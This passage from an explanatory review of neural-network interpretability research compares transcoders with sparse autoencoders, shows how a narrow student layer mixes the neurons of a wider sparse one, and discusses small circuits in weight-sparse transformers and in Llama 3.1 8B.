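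The transcoder also reconstructed the outputs with about a quarter of the autoencoder's error. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder can reconstruct outputs using convenient patterns that the network doesn't use, while a transcoder also has to reproduce when each pattern occurs. The transcoder had an advantage in this test because the block it imitated had almost the same form. It kept its lead when its k or its sparsity rule differed from the block's, but the lead may be smaller on ordinary MLP blocks, which have no top-k rule.

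The test uses the model's own neurons as the correct answer. This is reasonable for studying what the network computes, but some neurons may represent more than one factor, since top-k training can merge factors that occur together.

### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

In their last experiment, Korznikov and colleagues reversed the process to see how mixed neurons arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, the student, to imitate the middle layer, which has 8,192. The student reproduced the middle layer's outputs with an error of about 8% of their variance.

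To relate the two layers, they calculated how active each student neuron is on average when a given original neuron is active. For each original neuron, about 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of this activity. In the other direction, each student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original neurons. The second number largely follows from the first, because if each of the 8,192 original neurons is linked to 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron is linked to an average of 160 original neurons.

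For example, one student neuron mainly mixes four source neurons. The first responds to "own" and favours names of body parts, the second responds to "they" and favours verbs, the third responds to "together", and the fourth responds to "upon" and favours expressions of time. Each student neuron's weights were also similar to a weighted average of its sources' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled sources.

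These results support the explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons become polysemantic because a narrow layer imitates a wider sparse one. Unlike the factors in the toy models, the original neurons here came from training on text. However, the student was trained only to copy a sparse layer, and a dense layer trained directly on text may mix its factors differently.

There is weaker support for the further claim that original neurons which are often active together end up in the same student neurons. Two such originals would have similar average effects on the student even if the student kept them apart, because the averages cover many of the same tokens. The same overlap may make the figure of 20 student neurons per original too high, since up to seven other originals are active at the same time.

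All these findings come from five-layer models trained on children's stories. The 35 models use the same random seed, and the main interpretability score is based on 100 neurons per model. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, which may be harder to assign to single neurons than concepts like loud noises or hunger.

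### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

Limiting the connections between neurons can also make circuits small. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. The models also mildly limit activity, leaving one activation in four non-zero.

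Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well with every other neuron fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early MLP block contains one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The second neuron therefore represents a whole factor, the type of mark, on its own. An attention block then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Some, but not all, of the neurons in these circuits were also monosemantic on the rest of the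 training data.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. A long list dilutes this average, which led to the correct prediction that the model would fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and expect that these models will probably never match the most capable ones. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which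 is not true of dense models.

### Small circuits in ordinary models

If ordinary transformers already have small circuits of neurons, then finding them in a model trained with a limit on active neurons is weak evidence that the limit helps. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model with 8 billion parameters. In their main test, the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

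Circuits of about 200 MLP neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, counting a neuron separately for each position in the sentence. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder neurons were about as small. Earlier studies had found ordinary neurons much less suitable, and Arora and colleagues identify two reasons. First, those studies used the outputs of the MLP blocks, where the hidden neurons have already been compressed and mixed. Using the hidden neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier studies used a worse method of estimating each neuron's influence, and a better one closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

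The circuit sizes in the three studies aren't directly comparable. Arora and colleagues looked for one circuit per type of sentence and held the other neurons at their average activation, while Korznikov and colleagues looked for one circuit per prompt and set the other neurons to zero. The studies also used different models, and their tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Of the two studies that trained sparse models, only Gao and colleagues' has a dense baseline.

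A small circuit also doesn't require monosemantic neurons. If a neuron responds to both plural subjects and French cooking, its second meaning doesn't affect a test that contains only simple sentences about athletes and secretaries. Arora and colleagues show that a few ordinary neurons can control a behaviour, but understanding what those neurons do on all other text still requires them to be monosemantic. For that purpose, the difference between 0.667 and 0.866 at equal width is stronger evidence for limiting active neurons than the size of any circuit.
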